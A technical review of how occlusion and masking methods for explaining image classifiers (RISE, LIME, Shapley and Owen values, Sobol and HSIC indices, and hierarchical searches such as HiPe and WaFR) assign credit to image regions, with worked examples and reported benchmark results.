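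Small patches can also amplify noise and give unstable estimates, while large ones may remove several features at once, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which explains why a network places two inputs close together or far apart, found that finer random masks need more model runs. Its default is a grid of 8 by 8 cells with 1,000 masks, but the best settings depend on the image.

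### How merging pixels changes Shapley values

Grouping pixels into patches changes how Shapley values divide credit, even if no blurring occurs. Suppose the output is 1 when pixels 1, 2 and 3 all keep their original content, and 0 otherwise. Each pixel has a Shapley value of 1/3. If pixels 1 and 2 become one patch, the patch and pixel 3 each get 1/2, because the output is 1 only when both are kept. The patch gets less than the 2/3 its pixels had in total, and pixel 3's value rises although neither it nor the model has changed.

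Game theorists call this the joint-bargaining paradox. *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value* (Besner, 2021) traces it to John Harsanyi, who noticed that players weaken their position relative to everyone else when they join into a single bargaining unit. One explanation is that they exchange several "rights to talk" for one.

A formula based on *dividends* shows when merging matters. The dividend $h(S)$ of a set of units is the part of the output that appears only when all of them are present, beyond what its smaller subsets already account for. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the units in its set:

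$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{h(S)}{|S|}.$$

In the earlier photograph of a dog, the dividends are 0.7 for the head, 0.6 for the body and −0.5 for the pair. The pair's dividend is negative because the two parts overlap. Subtracting half of the 0.5 from each part's dividend gives 0.45 for the head and 0.35 for the body, as before.

Merging pixels into patches can change how a set's dividend is split. Before merging, if a patch holds $p$ of the set's $s$ pixels, those pixels together receive $p/s$ of the dividend. After merging, the patch receives $1/q$, where $q$ is the number of patches the set touches. The two shares agree for every patch only when the set has the same number of pixels in each patch it touches. If the model needs 255 pixels from one patch and one from another, merging cuts the first patch's share from 255/256 to 1/2.

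Two known results are special cases of this rule. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values when the groups do not interact and their features are statistically independent. Independence is unnecessary with a fixed baseline, because the values that replace the removed pixels then do not depend on the remaining pixels. Besner shows that the values also add up when the merged units do not interact with one another. Neither no-interaction condition is realistic for a photograph, because a network combines neighbouring pixels into edges and distant parts into objects.

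Jullum and colleagues also compared the two calculations in simulations with ten features. In a linear model with added products of two features from different groups, the interactions alone created no gap between the results, which matches the formula. A gap appeared when the features were correlated. The researchers also report a large gap for a non-linear model with independent features. Its interactions were also between pairs of features from different groups, for which the formula gives no gap, so the reported gap may come from errors in estimating the averages.

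Moving the patch grid can also change the result. Suppose a classifier needs a complete wheel and a headlight to recognise a car. If each fits inside its own patch, each gets half the credit. If the grid moves so that the wheel spans four patches, all of them necessary, those patches get 4/5 of the credit in total and the headlight gets 1/5.

The *Banzhaf value*, which averages over all subsets with equal weight, only partly avoids the problem. When two units merge, the value of the merged unit is the sum of their separate values. In the three-pixel example, pixels 1 and 2 have Banzhaf values of 1/4 each, and the merged patch has 1/2. But the merge also raises pixel 3 from 1/4 to 1/2, and merging all three pixels gives a patch with value 1, although their separate values sum to 3/4. The sum rule therefore does not hold in general for patches of more than two pixels.

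*Shapley Sets* (2023) finds groups of interacting features and gives each group a joint score instead of dividing the credit among its features. The three pixels in the example would get a single joint score of 1. In a deep image network, however, almost every pixel may interact with others, so applying the method strictly could put most of the image in one group.

Patch-level values are still correct. Jullum and colleagues point out that they are proper Shapley values for the chosen groups, and that grouping makes it easier to see an effect that would otherwise be divided among many dependent features. But a patch's value measures its contribution as a single participant, so it can't be checked by adding up the values of its pixels.

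### Do squares capture spatial relationships?

Yeh and colleagues also argue that removing squares "better captures spatial relationships in the images". If a relationship means that two parts, such as an eye and a nose, matter together, the map cannot show it because it has only one score per pixel. Removing a square measures the combined effect of the pixels inside it but, as Sarpong and Commey note, only while the rest of the image is visible.

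Removing squares makes the map smoother, which helps when the evidence is compact. The table compares removing one pixel with removing a 16 by 16 square for an additive model. In the first three rows, the evidence contributes 0.3 in total.

| Evidence | Drop from removing one relevant pixel | Largest drop from removing one square |
|---|---|---|
| A 16 by 16 block | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| A straight line 1 pixel wide and 150 long, parallel to the square's sides | 0.002 | 0.032 |
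| One pixel | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stripes 1 pixel wide, alternating between 0.002 and −0.002 per pixel | 0.002 or −0.002 | 0 |

If removing pixels changes the output by about 0.01 for irrelevant reasons, the block is easy to find with a square and impossible to find one pixel at a time. The line is also easier to detect with a square than with single pixels, but averaging the drops back over the pixels turns it into a band 31 pixels wide. A mask that followed the line would give the full drop of 0.3. Removing a square that contains the single important pixel produces the same drop as removing that pixel alone, but the map no longer shows the pixel's exact location.

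The stripes disappear because evidence for and against the label cancels inside the square. Removing squares can also miss a texture whose evidence all has the same sign, if the texture repeats across the image. In one of Bansal and colleagues' photographs, which shows a large white fence, removing even a 53-pixel patch hardly changed the probability, presumably because so much of the fence remained visible.

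The claim about spatial relationships therefore holds mainly for compact parts about as large as the square, and nobody knows how large those parts are before making the map. Seo and colleagues responded by dividing each photograph into 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 superpixels, removing each region separately, and averaging the five resulting maps, which took 62 altered images for each photograph. For a violin, the coarse divisions showed the overall shape and the fine ones showed details. A smaller Samoyed dog appeared clearly only with eight or more regions.

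Averaging maps from different scales gives more weight to the coarse ones, because removing a larger region usually causes a larger drop. If every pixel in an additive model contributed equally, each score in the two-region map would be 16 times as large as each score in the 32-region map. Fitting all the drops in one regression, as Yeh and colleagues do with squares of mixed sizes, avoids this because the regression accounts for the area each removal covers.

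## Masks that remove several regions at once

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on grass, and a classifier returns 1 for "dog" if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. Removing just one dog leaves the output at 1, so each dog gets a score drop of zero, the same as the grass.

A method can find both dogs if it removes several regions at once. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each region stays. The average output is 1 over the masks that keep the left dog and 1/2 over the masks that remove it, because half of those also remove the right dog. The same is true with the dogs swapped. For a patch of grass, the average is 3/4 whether the patch is kept or removed, because the output is 0 only in the quarter of masks that remove both dogs.

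The scores here depend more on the masks than on the formula that computes them from the outputs. If an image has 49 regions and the masks remove each one half the time, even the regression that Yeh and colleagues use for square removal gives each dog a score of 0.49 and every other region −0.01.

### RISE

RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, applies this idea with masks made from a coarse grid, partly to avoid the erratic outputs they expected from masking pixels independently. For a 224 by 224 image, it works as follows:

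1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, with each cell equal to 1 with probability 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, which makes each cell about 37 pixels wide. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, turns the borders between cells into gradual transitions.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position, so that the cells do not always fall in the same places.
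4. Multiply the image by the mask and run the classifier. Pixels where the mask is between 0 and 1 are partly faded.
5. Repeat with many masks, then average the masks, weighting each by the output it produced.

The score of pixel $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_{i,j},$$

where $N$ is the number of masks, $p$ is the probability of keeping a cell, $M_{i,j}$ is the value of mask $i$ at pixel $j$, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by trial, using 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

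This score estimates the average output when the pixel is visible, so even irrelevant regions get positive scores. In the two-dog photograph, each dog scores 1 and the grass scores 0.75. Only the differences between scores are informative, so a RISE score does not measure a region's contribution to the output, and the scores do not add up to the total drop.

The large common value also adds noise, because the formula divides by $pN$, the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, instead of the actual number. With 4,000 masks, the actual number typically differs from 2,000 by about 32, or 1.6%. A patch of grass therefore gets an error of about 0.012 from this source. This is much smaller than the gap of 0.25 between dogs and grass, but it could hide a region with a weak effect. Subtracting the average output from every output before weighting the masks would remove most of this error.

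RISE maps are also blurred. In an additive model, a single important pixel would appear as a smooth spot about 50 pixels wide at half its peak value.

In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, ResNet-50 gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. On ImageNet, RISE did better than a sliding square 64 pixels wide on both of their tests. With ResNet-50, its deletion score was 0.108 against 0.142 for the square (lower is better), and its insertion score was 0.727 against 0.662 (higher is better). But the square moved 8 pixels at a time and needed only 441 runs, while RISE used 18 times as many, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of removing several regions together.

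### How much to remove at once

The best keep probability $p$ depends on how the classifier combines evidence from different regions. Suppose $m$ regions matter. If any one of them is enough for the label, keeping a particular one raises the average output by $(1-p)^{m-1}$, the probability that all the others are removed. If the classifier needs all of them, the increase is $p^{m-1}$, the probability that all the others are present.

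| Rise in average output from keeping one region | Keep 10% | Keep 50% | Keep 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of two is enough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Any one of five is enough | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| All five are necessary | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Removing one region at a time is similar to using a keep probability close to 1. It finds parts that are all necessary but misses parts that can replace one another. Showing one region at a time has the opposite strengths. Keeping half the regions works for both kinds of evidence when few regions are involved, but the effect becomes weak when there are many, such as in a long fence or a flock of birds.

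Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, found that the keep probability can affect whether RISE gives repeatable maps. They ran RISE three times per image with independent sets of 32,768 masks, at least four times the number that Petsiuk and colleagues used, and measured the distance between the three maps. At a keep probability of 0.5, the maps agreed for only 389 of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For a photograph labelled "goldfish", the maps disagreed at 0.5 but agreed at 0.1, though only as the number of masks approached 32,768. The formula predicts this result when each of many regions is enough to identify the object, but Brunke and colleagues did not test that explanation.

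The figure of 389 depends on what counts as agreement. Brunke and colleagues set the limit at the most common distance in their sample, so many images were bound to exceed it. However, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) reported separate evidence of instability in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. On 500 photographs, RISE maps made with 7,000 masks had an average rank correlation of only 0.73 with RISE maps made with 10,000.

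A finer grid could give a sharper map, but it also has more cells to estimate. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) used RISE with an 8 by 8 grid and 4,000 masks on four networks. On maps of faulty chips on silicon wafers, RISE had deletion scores (lower is better) between 0.09 and 0.13, compared with 0.22 to 0.54 for explanations computed from the networks' internal workings. On photographs of manufactured objects, it did worse than Grad-CAM on three of the four networks. With a ResNet-18, RISE scored 0.886 and Grad-CAM scored 0.413.

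Grids of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 cells did not consistently improve the results on those photographs. The vision transformer's score worsened from 0.656 to 0.989 with the 16 by 16 grid and 0.914 with the 32 by 32 grid. The finer maps may have been too noisy, because Jia and colleagues kept the total at 4,000 masks, so the number of masks per cell fell from about 62 to 16 and then 4.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining any kind of classifier. For an image, LIME makes superpixels instead of square cells, greys out random sets of them, and records the classifier's outputs. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to masks that leave more of the image intact. The fitted coefficients are the superpixels' scores, and users usually look only at the few superpixels with the highest scores.

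LIME describes the model's behaviour on images with about half their content missing, although the L in its name stands for "local". *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that the standard software keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2, as RISE does with its cells. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60 of them. The default weights run from 0.34 for a mask that keeps 40 to 0.67 for one that keeps 60, compared with 1 for the intact photograph.

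Garreau and Mardaoui derived the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of masks grows. When all masks have equal weight, the coefficient of superpixel $j$ is

$$\beta_j = 2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[u \mid j \text{ kept}] - \mathbb{E}[u]\bigr),$$

where $u$ is the output on a masked image. In the two-dog photograph, each dog gets $2(1-0.75)=0.5$ and the grass gets 0. These values also equal the difference between the average outputs with the region kept and removed, which is the Banzhaf value.

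The first term in the bracket is the RISE score. With the same regions, masks and fill, this version of LIME subtracts a constant from every RISE score and doubles the result, so the two methods rank the regions in the same order. Their maps differ mainly because LIME uses superpixels, while RISE uses soft, shifting squares.

The formula also confirms that coefficients shrink when a classifier needs many regions at once. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that returns 1 only if every pixel of a given shape is bright. If the shape spans $m$ superpixels, each gets a coefficient of $1/2^{m-1}$, or about 0.06 for five superpixels. A finer segmentation can therefore make the same evidence look weaker.

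Some properties of an image do not belong to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain this prediction, and the same is true of square patches.

### Optimised masks

Random sampling spends many runs on masks that reveal little. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead search for one mask that removes as little as possible while lowering the output as much as possible. With $m_j$ equal to 1 where pixel $j$ stays and 0 where it goes, the search minimises

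$$\lambda\sum_j (1-m_j) + f(x_m),$$

where $x_m$ is the masked image and $\lambda$ sets the price of removing more. They call this the deletion game. In the preservation game, the search looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the output high.

In the image with two dogs, the deletion game has to cover both, because the output stays at 1 if either is visible. The preservation game has to keep only one dog, and it can be either one. When the classifier needs two parts together, removing either part is enough to lower the output, but preserving the output requires keeping both.

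An unrestricted search for a mask tends to find artefacts. One mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp shapes in the sky instead of removing the pole that the classifier had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi countered this by optimising a 28 by 28 mask and enlarging it smoothly, penalising abrupt changes within it, and shifting it by a few pixels during the search. They also used blur as the fill, because flat colours and noise made artefacts easier to create.

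The search takes 300 steps, far fewer than RISE's thousands of runs, but each step also requires the model's gradient, so the search does not work on a classifier that returns only its output. The penalty $\lambda$ is also hard to choose. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes that choice by fixing the mask's area and searching for the best smooth mask of that size. In Fel and colleagues' timings, this method took 26 seconds per image, compared with 13 for RISE.

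When the aim was to suppress the score by blurring one box, Fong and Vedaldi's masks led to smaller boxes than the other methods they tested. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, and covering the spoon by hand lowered the score more than covering the jar. But on the pointing game with crowded photographs, the sliding square was right 44.5% of the time and the optimised mask 37.5%. Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their mask to do well on this test, because the smallest decisive region need not contain the whole object. They also noticed that the mask handled very small objects poorly.

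### Measuring variance and dependence

RISE and LIME compare average outputs. Fel and colleagues instead measure how much of the variation in the output involves each patch. Their masks are 11 by 11 grids of hard-edged squares, and each square has a random brightness between 0, which is black, and 1, which is the original. The score of patch $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(u \mid \text{all patches except } i)\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}.$$

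To estimate the effect of patch $i$, the program takes 32 random masks, changes only that patch in each, and records the squared change in the output. This is close to moving a square over the image, except that the rest of the image is randomly darkened each time. With 121 patches, the whole map takes $32\times(121+2)=3{,}936$ runs of the classifier.

If masks either keep or remove each patch entirely, the output's variance in the two-dog example is 3/16. When the right dog is present, changing the left dog has no effect. When the right dog is absent, the left dog alone determines the output, and the variance is 1/4. The average of 0 and 1/4 is 1/8, and dividing this by the total variance of 3/16 gives each dog an index of 2/3. The grass has an index of 0. The first-order index, which counts only a patch's separate effect, is 1/3 for each dog. The two indices differ because the dogs' effects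 depend on each other.

Variance has no sign, so evidence against the label scores as highly as evidence for it. Fel and colleagues offer a version that takes its sign from the score drop when the patch alone is removed. This version again misses both dogs, because removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged, and the index is then multiplied by the sign of zero, which is zero. In a real network, the drop would be slightly above or below zero, so a useful region could get the wrong sign.

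On 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a version of ResNet-50, the unsigned index had a deletion score of 0.121, where lower is better. RISE scored 0.127 with about twice as many runs. Single-region occlusion scored 0.350, worse than the 0.235 for removing pixels in random order. The 64-pixel square did much better in Petsiuk and colleagues' tests, so the settings probably explain much of the poor result.

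*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) keeps the random masks but replaces the variance with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. The masks are 7 by 7 grids of hard-edged squares, each kept or blacked out with equal probability. With these masks, the HSIC for a patch is proportional to a squared distance between the distribution of outputs when the patch is kept and the distribution when it is removed.

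HSIC can therefore detect effects that don't change the average output. If the output is always 0.5 with a patch in place, and 0 or 1 equally often without it, the average is 0.5 either way. RISE and LIME would rank that patch with the irrelevant ones, while HSIC would give it a positive score. Like the Sobol index, HSIC doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the output.

HSIC also needs fewer runs because every mask contributes to every patch's score. With 1,536 runs on ResNet-50, it took 1.7 seconds per image, compared with 5.3 for the Sobol method and 8.4 for RISE. HSIC had the best deletion score, 0.105 against 0.121 for Sobol and 0.114 for RISE. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.554 against 0.481 for HSIC. Novello and colleagues suggest that deletion favours sharp maps like theirs, while insertion favours more spread-out maps like those of RISE. The methods use different masks,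 so the results do not show which summary is better.

The same outputs can identify pairs of patches that matter together. Novello and colleagues compute HSIC for two patches jointly and subtract their separate scores. In a photograph of a puma, the highest-scoring single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2, while the pair of patches containing the left and right whiskers had a joint effect of 9.2. They chose their examples to illustrate the technique and report that not all images have significant interactions.

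### Which choices affect the score

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested over 300 combinations of the segmentation, masks and formulas from these methods. They ran the tests on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. They divided each image into about 49 segments, either squares in a 7 by 7 grid or superpixels from SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position.

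Each map's score is its symmetric relevance gain, which applies the deletion test in both directions and fills deleted pixels with the image's mean colour. The score is the average output when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first minus the average when the highest-ranked are removed first, in percentage points, so higher is better.

| Masks | Model runs | Average drop when removed | Average output when kept (RISE) | Linear fit (LIME) | Shapley-weighted fit |
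|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one segment | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Keep only one segment | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random half | 50 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Random half | 400 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Random half | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
| Fewest removed or kept first | 400 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 |
| Fewest removed or kept first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 18.8 |

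With 400 runs, random masks raised the score from 13.3 to between 22.3 and 24.1. Using 10 to 20 times as many runs added only another 1.7 to 2.7 points. Even with 50 runs, averaging over random masks did slightly better than removing each segment once.

With enough random masks, the choice of formula changed the result by less than two points. This is expected from the algebra, since three of the formulas rank segments identically when they use every mask with equal weight. The linear fits did badly with 50 runs because they estimated 49 coefficients and a constant from 50 outputs, leaving no extra outputs to average out the noise.

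The last two rows use an order meant to resemble KernelSHAP's default: first the masks that remove or keep one segment, then two, and so on. With 49 segments, 2,352 masks remove or keep exactly two and 36,848 remove or keep exactly three, so even 8,000 runs included no mask that removed between 4 and 45 segments. The Shapley-weighted fit did better with random halves (24.0) than with this order (18.8). Sampling the sizes at random, as KernelSHAP's weights allow, would include some intermediate masks and might do better than the strict order.

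Pihlgren and Främling also compared squares with superpixels, and compared maps that give each segment one score with maps whose scores vary within segments. All the masks had soft edges, so each segment faded into its neighbours. They scored individual pixels by averaging the scores of nearby segments, weighting each by how strongly its mask covered the pixel. The table gives the range across the same four formulas, with the same kind of smoothing for both segmentations.

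| Segments | One score per segment | One score per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 grid | 14.6 to 15.8 | 16.5 to 17.8 |
| SLIC superpixels | 17.1 to 18.0 | 17.6 to 18.8 |

Superpixels outperformed the grid by 2.2 to 2.9 points when each segment had a single score, but by only 1.0 to 1.6 after smoothing. A smoothed grid nearly matched unsmoothed superpixels. These averages include the weaker ways of choosing masks, so the difference could be larger or smaller with thousands of random masks.

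Whether the segments were squares or superpixels thus mattered much less than whether they were removed one at a time or in random sets. Pihlgren and Främling left out RISE's random shifts because most of the other formulas require fixed segments. Those shifts might help squares further, since they vary where the borders fall. Pihlgren and Främling also acknowledge that the scores do not show that people find one kind of map more useful.

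### Squares or superpixels

Superpixels probably do better because their borders tend to follow the edges of objects. A square on the outline of a dog contains both dog and grass, so both get the same score, while a good superpixel contains only one of them.

That advantage depends on the segmentation. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared segmentation algorithms on images from malaria diagnosis and found that LIME's explanations changed with the algorithm. The default, Quick-Shift, agreed least with the areas a person had marked as relevant. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users select the superpixels by hand, which brings human judgement into the explanation and requires extra work for every image.

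Borders that follow edges can also leave an object recognisable after its removal. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they filled every superpixel except one with its own mean colour, which is LIME's default, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%. The differences in colour between neighbouring superpixels had preserved the outlines. Sokol and Flach add that small superpixels make this worse, because their colours are already nearly uniform. Small squares filled with their own mean colours would have the same problem, but large ones would cut across the outlines.

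Squares are simpler to produce because a program needs only a grid size. Two researchers who choose the same size get the same regions. The regions also stay in the same place from image to image, so researchers can average explanation maps over a set of aligned images, such as scans or wafer maps.

Squares can also line up with the patches of a vision transformer. In a 224 by 224 image, each cell of a fixed 7 by 7 grid covers exactly four patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a hard-edged mask removes whole patches and leaves the others intact. The grid that Novello and colleagues use has this property. The 11 by 11 grid of the Sobol method does not, and neither does RISE, because it shifts and softens its cells. The border of a superpixel usually cuts through patches. Pihlgren and Främling tested only convolutional networks, so the advantage they found for superpixels may not hold for transformers.

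## Searching from large patches to small ones

Removing every square in a fixed grid takes the same number of model runs wherever the evidence lies. For an image of side $L$ and non-overlapping squares of side $w$, the number is

$$1 + \left(\frac{L}{w}\right)^2,$$

including one run for the original image. With 16-pixel squares, a 224 by 224 photograph needs 197 runs and an image 8,192 pixels wide needs 262,145. Larger squares would bring the number down, but to explain the large image in 197 runs they would have to be 585 pixels wide. That is far too coarse to locate a scratch on a product or a small cluster of tumour cells.

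Moving the square by less than its own width requires more altered copies of the image. Moving it one pixel at a time gives about as many positions as there are pixels, whatever the size of the square. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, faced this problem when they studied networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They centred squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels on every pixel of a 224 by 224 image and averaged the three score drops. This takes 150,528 altered copies for one network and about 9 million for all 60 networks they studied.

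Re Depaolini and Hasson report that square masking took around two hours per image, which they call prohibitive. They left it out of their check of whether retrained copies of a network give the same map. For that check, they ran all 60 networks on only a small sample of images. LIME needed 1,200 masks per image for each network.

Many of the 9 million runs were near-duplicates. Two 65-pixel squares centred on neighbouring pixels share 98% of their area, so moving the large square eight pixels at a time would have cut its 50,176 runs to 784 with little loss of detail. Moving a 3-pixel square that far each time would leave gaps, so to save runs on small squares, a method has to choose where to try them.

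### Splitting only the squares that matter

Coarse-to-fine search removes a few large squares, splits those whose removal changes the output, and repeats the test on the smaller pieces. If the model is additive and no pixel lowers the label's score, the search misses no pixel that contributes to the score, because removing any square that contains such a pixel lowers the score. Real classifiers are not additive, so the result of testing a square depends on how the rest of the image looks during the test.

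*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) introduces HiPe, which removes one block at a time and leaves the rest of the image intact. On a 224 by 224 photograph, it starts with an 8 by 8 grid and removes overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 cells, which takes 49 runs of the classifier. It then halves the cell size and tries only blocks where the map so far reaches the midpoint between its lowest and highest scores. A map took under a second, compared with 24 to 26 seconds for RISE. HiPe was slightly less accurate than RISE on the pointing game, scoring 54.6% against 55.6% on one set of photographs and 85.6% against 88.9% on another. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe misses regions that matter only in combination, because it changes one place at a time.

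h-Shap takes almost the opposite approach. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, divide the image into quadrants, run the model on all 16 combinations of them, and compute exact Shapley values for the four. They then divide each quadrant with a positive value in the same way, with everything outside it replaced by the baseline. For an image of $n$ pixels with $k$ relevant ones, the search takes at most $16k\log_4 n$ runs.

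The resulting map equals the exact pixel-level Shapley values if any one relevant pixel is enough for the label. A few pixels are rarely enough in practice, so the search needs a minimum square size. When Teneggi and colleagues tested a network that detects malaria parasites in blood smears, the map failed once the squares shrank to 5 by 5 pixels, because the network could not recognise such a small piece of a cell. An object that straddles the border between quadrants can cause the same problem at any square size.

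PartitionSHAP tests each part of the image both with and without its neighbours. It cuts the image in half along its longer side, then cuts the halves, and so on. The scores are *Owen values*, a variant of Shapley values in which the units outside a group can only join or leave as whole groups. According to the documentation of SHAP, the library that includes PartitionSHAP, the number of runs needed to compute them exactly grows with the square of the number of units instead of exponentially.

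Quadratic growth still means too many runs when the parts are pixels. Each cut also doubles the number of surroundings in which the method must test a part, so following one part through $d$ cuts takes $2(2^d-1)$ runs. Narrowing a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to a 14 by 14 square takes eight cuts and 510 runs. PartitionSHAP therefore stops after a fixed number of runs, always splitting the part with the highest total score, and leaves many surroundings untested.

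The search would use its budget better if it needed fewer cuts. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Owen values but replaces the rectangles with a tree built from the image. The method starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions whose union has the best combination of similar colours, small area and short outline. The search then runs down this tree, so a cut is more likely to separate an object from its background.

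Rashid and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs, and their tree, which is built from the image, did better across seven experiments. They also asked 20 people to rank four maps by how well they explained a prediction. The map from their tree came first in 51% of the rankings, and the map from the rectangles came first in 6%. Much of that preference may be due to clean outlines, which do not show that a map describes the model correctly.

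The table shows how each search would handle two important regions that lie in different squares from the start, if the budget is large enough and the output is exactly 0 or 1.

| Method | Rest of the image during the test | Either region is enough | Both regions are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | Intact | Misses both | Finds both |
| h-Shap | Removed, except for combinations of the neighbouring quadrants | Finds both | Finds the two quadrants, then nothing inside them |
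| PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT | Other parts both present and removed | Finds both | Finds both |

### How WaFR combines search and regression

In November 2026, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, introduced Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR) for images much larger than the usual 224 pixels. It searches in the same way as HiPe, with the rest of the image intact, and adds a regression on random masks to cover what the search leaves out. The removed squares show a low-detail version of the image. The procedure is:

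1. Run the model on the original image and record the *logit* for the label, which is the raw score before the model converts it to a probability.
2. Divide the image into a 4 by 4 grid and remove each of the 16 squares in turn.
3. Select the squares whose removal changed the logit by more than a quarter of the largest change at that level. The change can go in either direction.
4. Divide each selected square into four and remove each piece in turn.
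5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the squares reach the minimum size or the runs reach a limit, which is 2,048 including those for the regression.
6. Run the model on 127 random masks over a 16 by 16 grid and fit a score to each of the 256 cells.
7. Rank the pixels in the small squares that the search found first, and all other pixels by the regression.

WaFR ranks pixels within the small squares by adding up the drops for every square that contained them, from the largest to the smallest. It divides each drop by the removed area squared and halves its weight for each level above the smallest square. A drop therefore counts 32 times as much for one square as the same drop would for the larger square one level up.

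The regression has to estimate 256 scores from 127 outputs, so least squares alone cannot determine them. WaFR adds a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients that pushes most of them to zero. It also lets the fit describe the scores as individual cells or as *Haar wavelets*, which are patterns that contrast one half of a square block with the other. The fit then needs only a few cells to describe a small spot or a few wavelets to describe a broad region. In effect, the regression needs few masks because it assumes that the important cells are either few or next to each other.

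Many cells get the same score, often zero. WaFR breaks these ties with a small correction, the difference between the average output when a cell is kept and when it is removed.

### The cost of the search

The original image and the first grid take 17 runs. Each square that the search splits takes four more. If it splits at most $k$ squares at each level, the total is at most

$$17 + 4k\,\ell, \qquad \ell = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{L}{4w} \right\rceil,$$

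where $w$ is now the side of the smallest square and $\ell$ is the number of times that the search can divide a square of the first grid. For an image 8,192 pixels wide and a smallest square of 16 pixels, $\ell$ is 7. With $k = 4$, the search takes at most $17 + 4\times4\times7 = 129$ runs, against 262,145 for a fixed grid of 16-pixel squares. The 127 masks for the regression bring the total to 256.

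| Side of the image | Fixed 16-pixel squares | Search with $k = 4$, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,025 | 65 |
| 2,048 | 16,385 | 97 |
| 8,192 | 262,145 | 129 |
| 65,536 | 16,777,217 | 177 |

Doubling the side of the image quadruples the number of runs the fixed grid needs and adds 16 runs to the search. But $k$ depends on how widely the evidence spreads across the image, not on the user's choice. If every square mattered, a search without a limit would split them all and take 349,521 runs on the image 8,192 pixels wide, a third more than the fixed grid.

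### WaFR's results

Danese and colleagues first tested WaFR on artificial images in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image contained one checkerboard, 16 to 256 pixels wide, which small networks had to detect among squares with other patterns on a textured background. With a smallest square of 8 pixels, WaFR's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the checkerboard in at least 99.5% of cases at every image size up to 8,192 pixels.

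The number of runs rose from 168 for images 256 pixels wide to between 188 and 222 for images 8,192 pixels wide. In the largest images, 127 of these runs were for the regression masks and the other 61 to 95 were for the search, which means it split about one to two and a half squares per level. In another test on images of that size, with an additive classifier, the total rose from 201 runs for 1 target to 772 for 16, which matches the dependence on $k$ that the formula predicts.

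Other methods did much worse than WaFR on the largest artificial images with about the same number of runs. RISE found the checkerboard 25% of the time, HiPe about 4%, and a fixed grid less than 1%. With about 195 runs, the squares in a fixed grid are nearly 600 pixels wide, so even the square containing the checkerboard is mostly background. At 512 pixels, RISE did about as well as WaFR and HiPe did slightly better, but the fixed grid, PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT were still far behind.

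These images suit the search because all the evidence is in one compact place. On photographs of lymph node tissue, cropped to between 512 and 8,192 pixels, WaFR's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the marked tumour only 52% to 64% of the time. WaFR also took more runs, 316 to 559, which suggests that more squares mattered.

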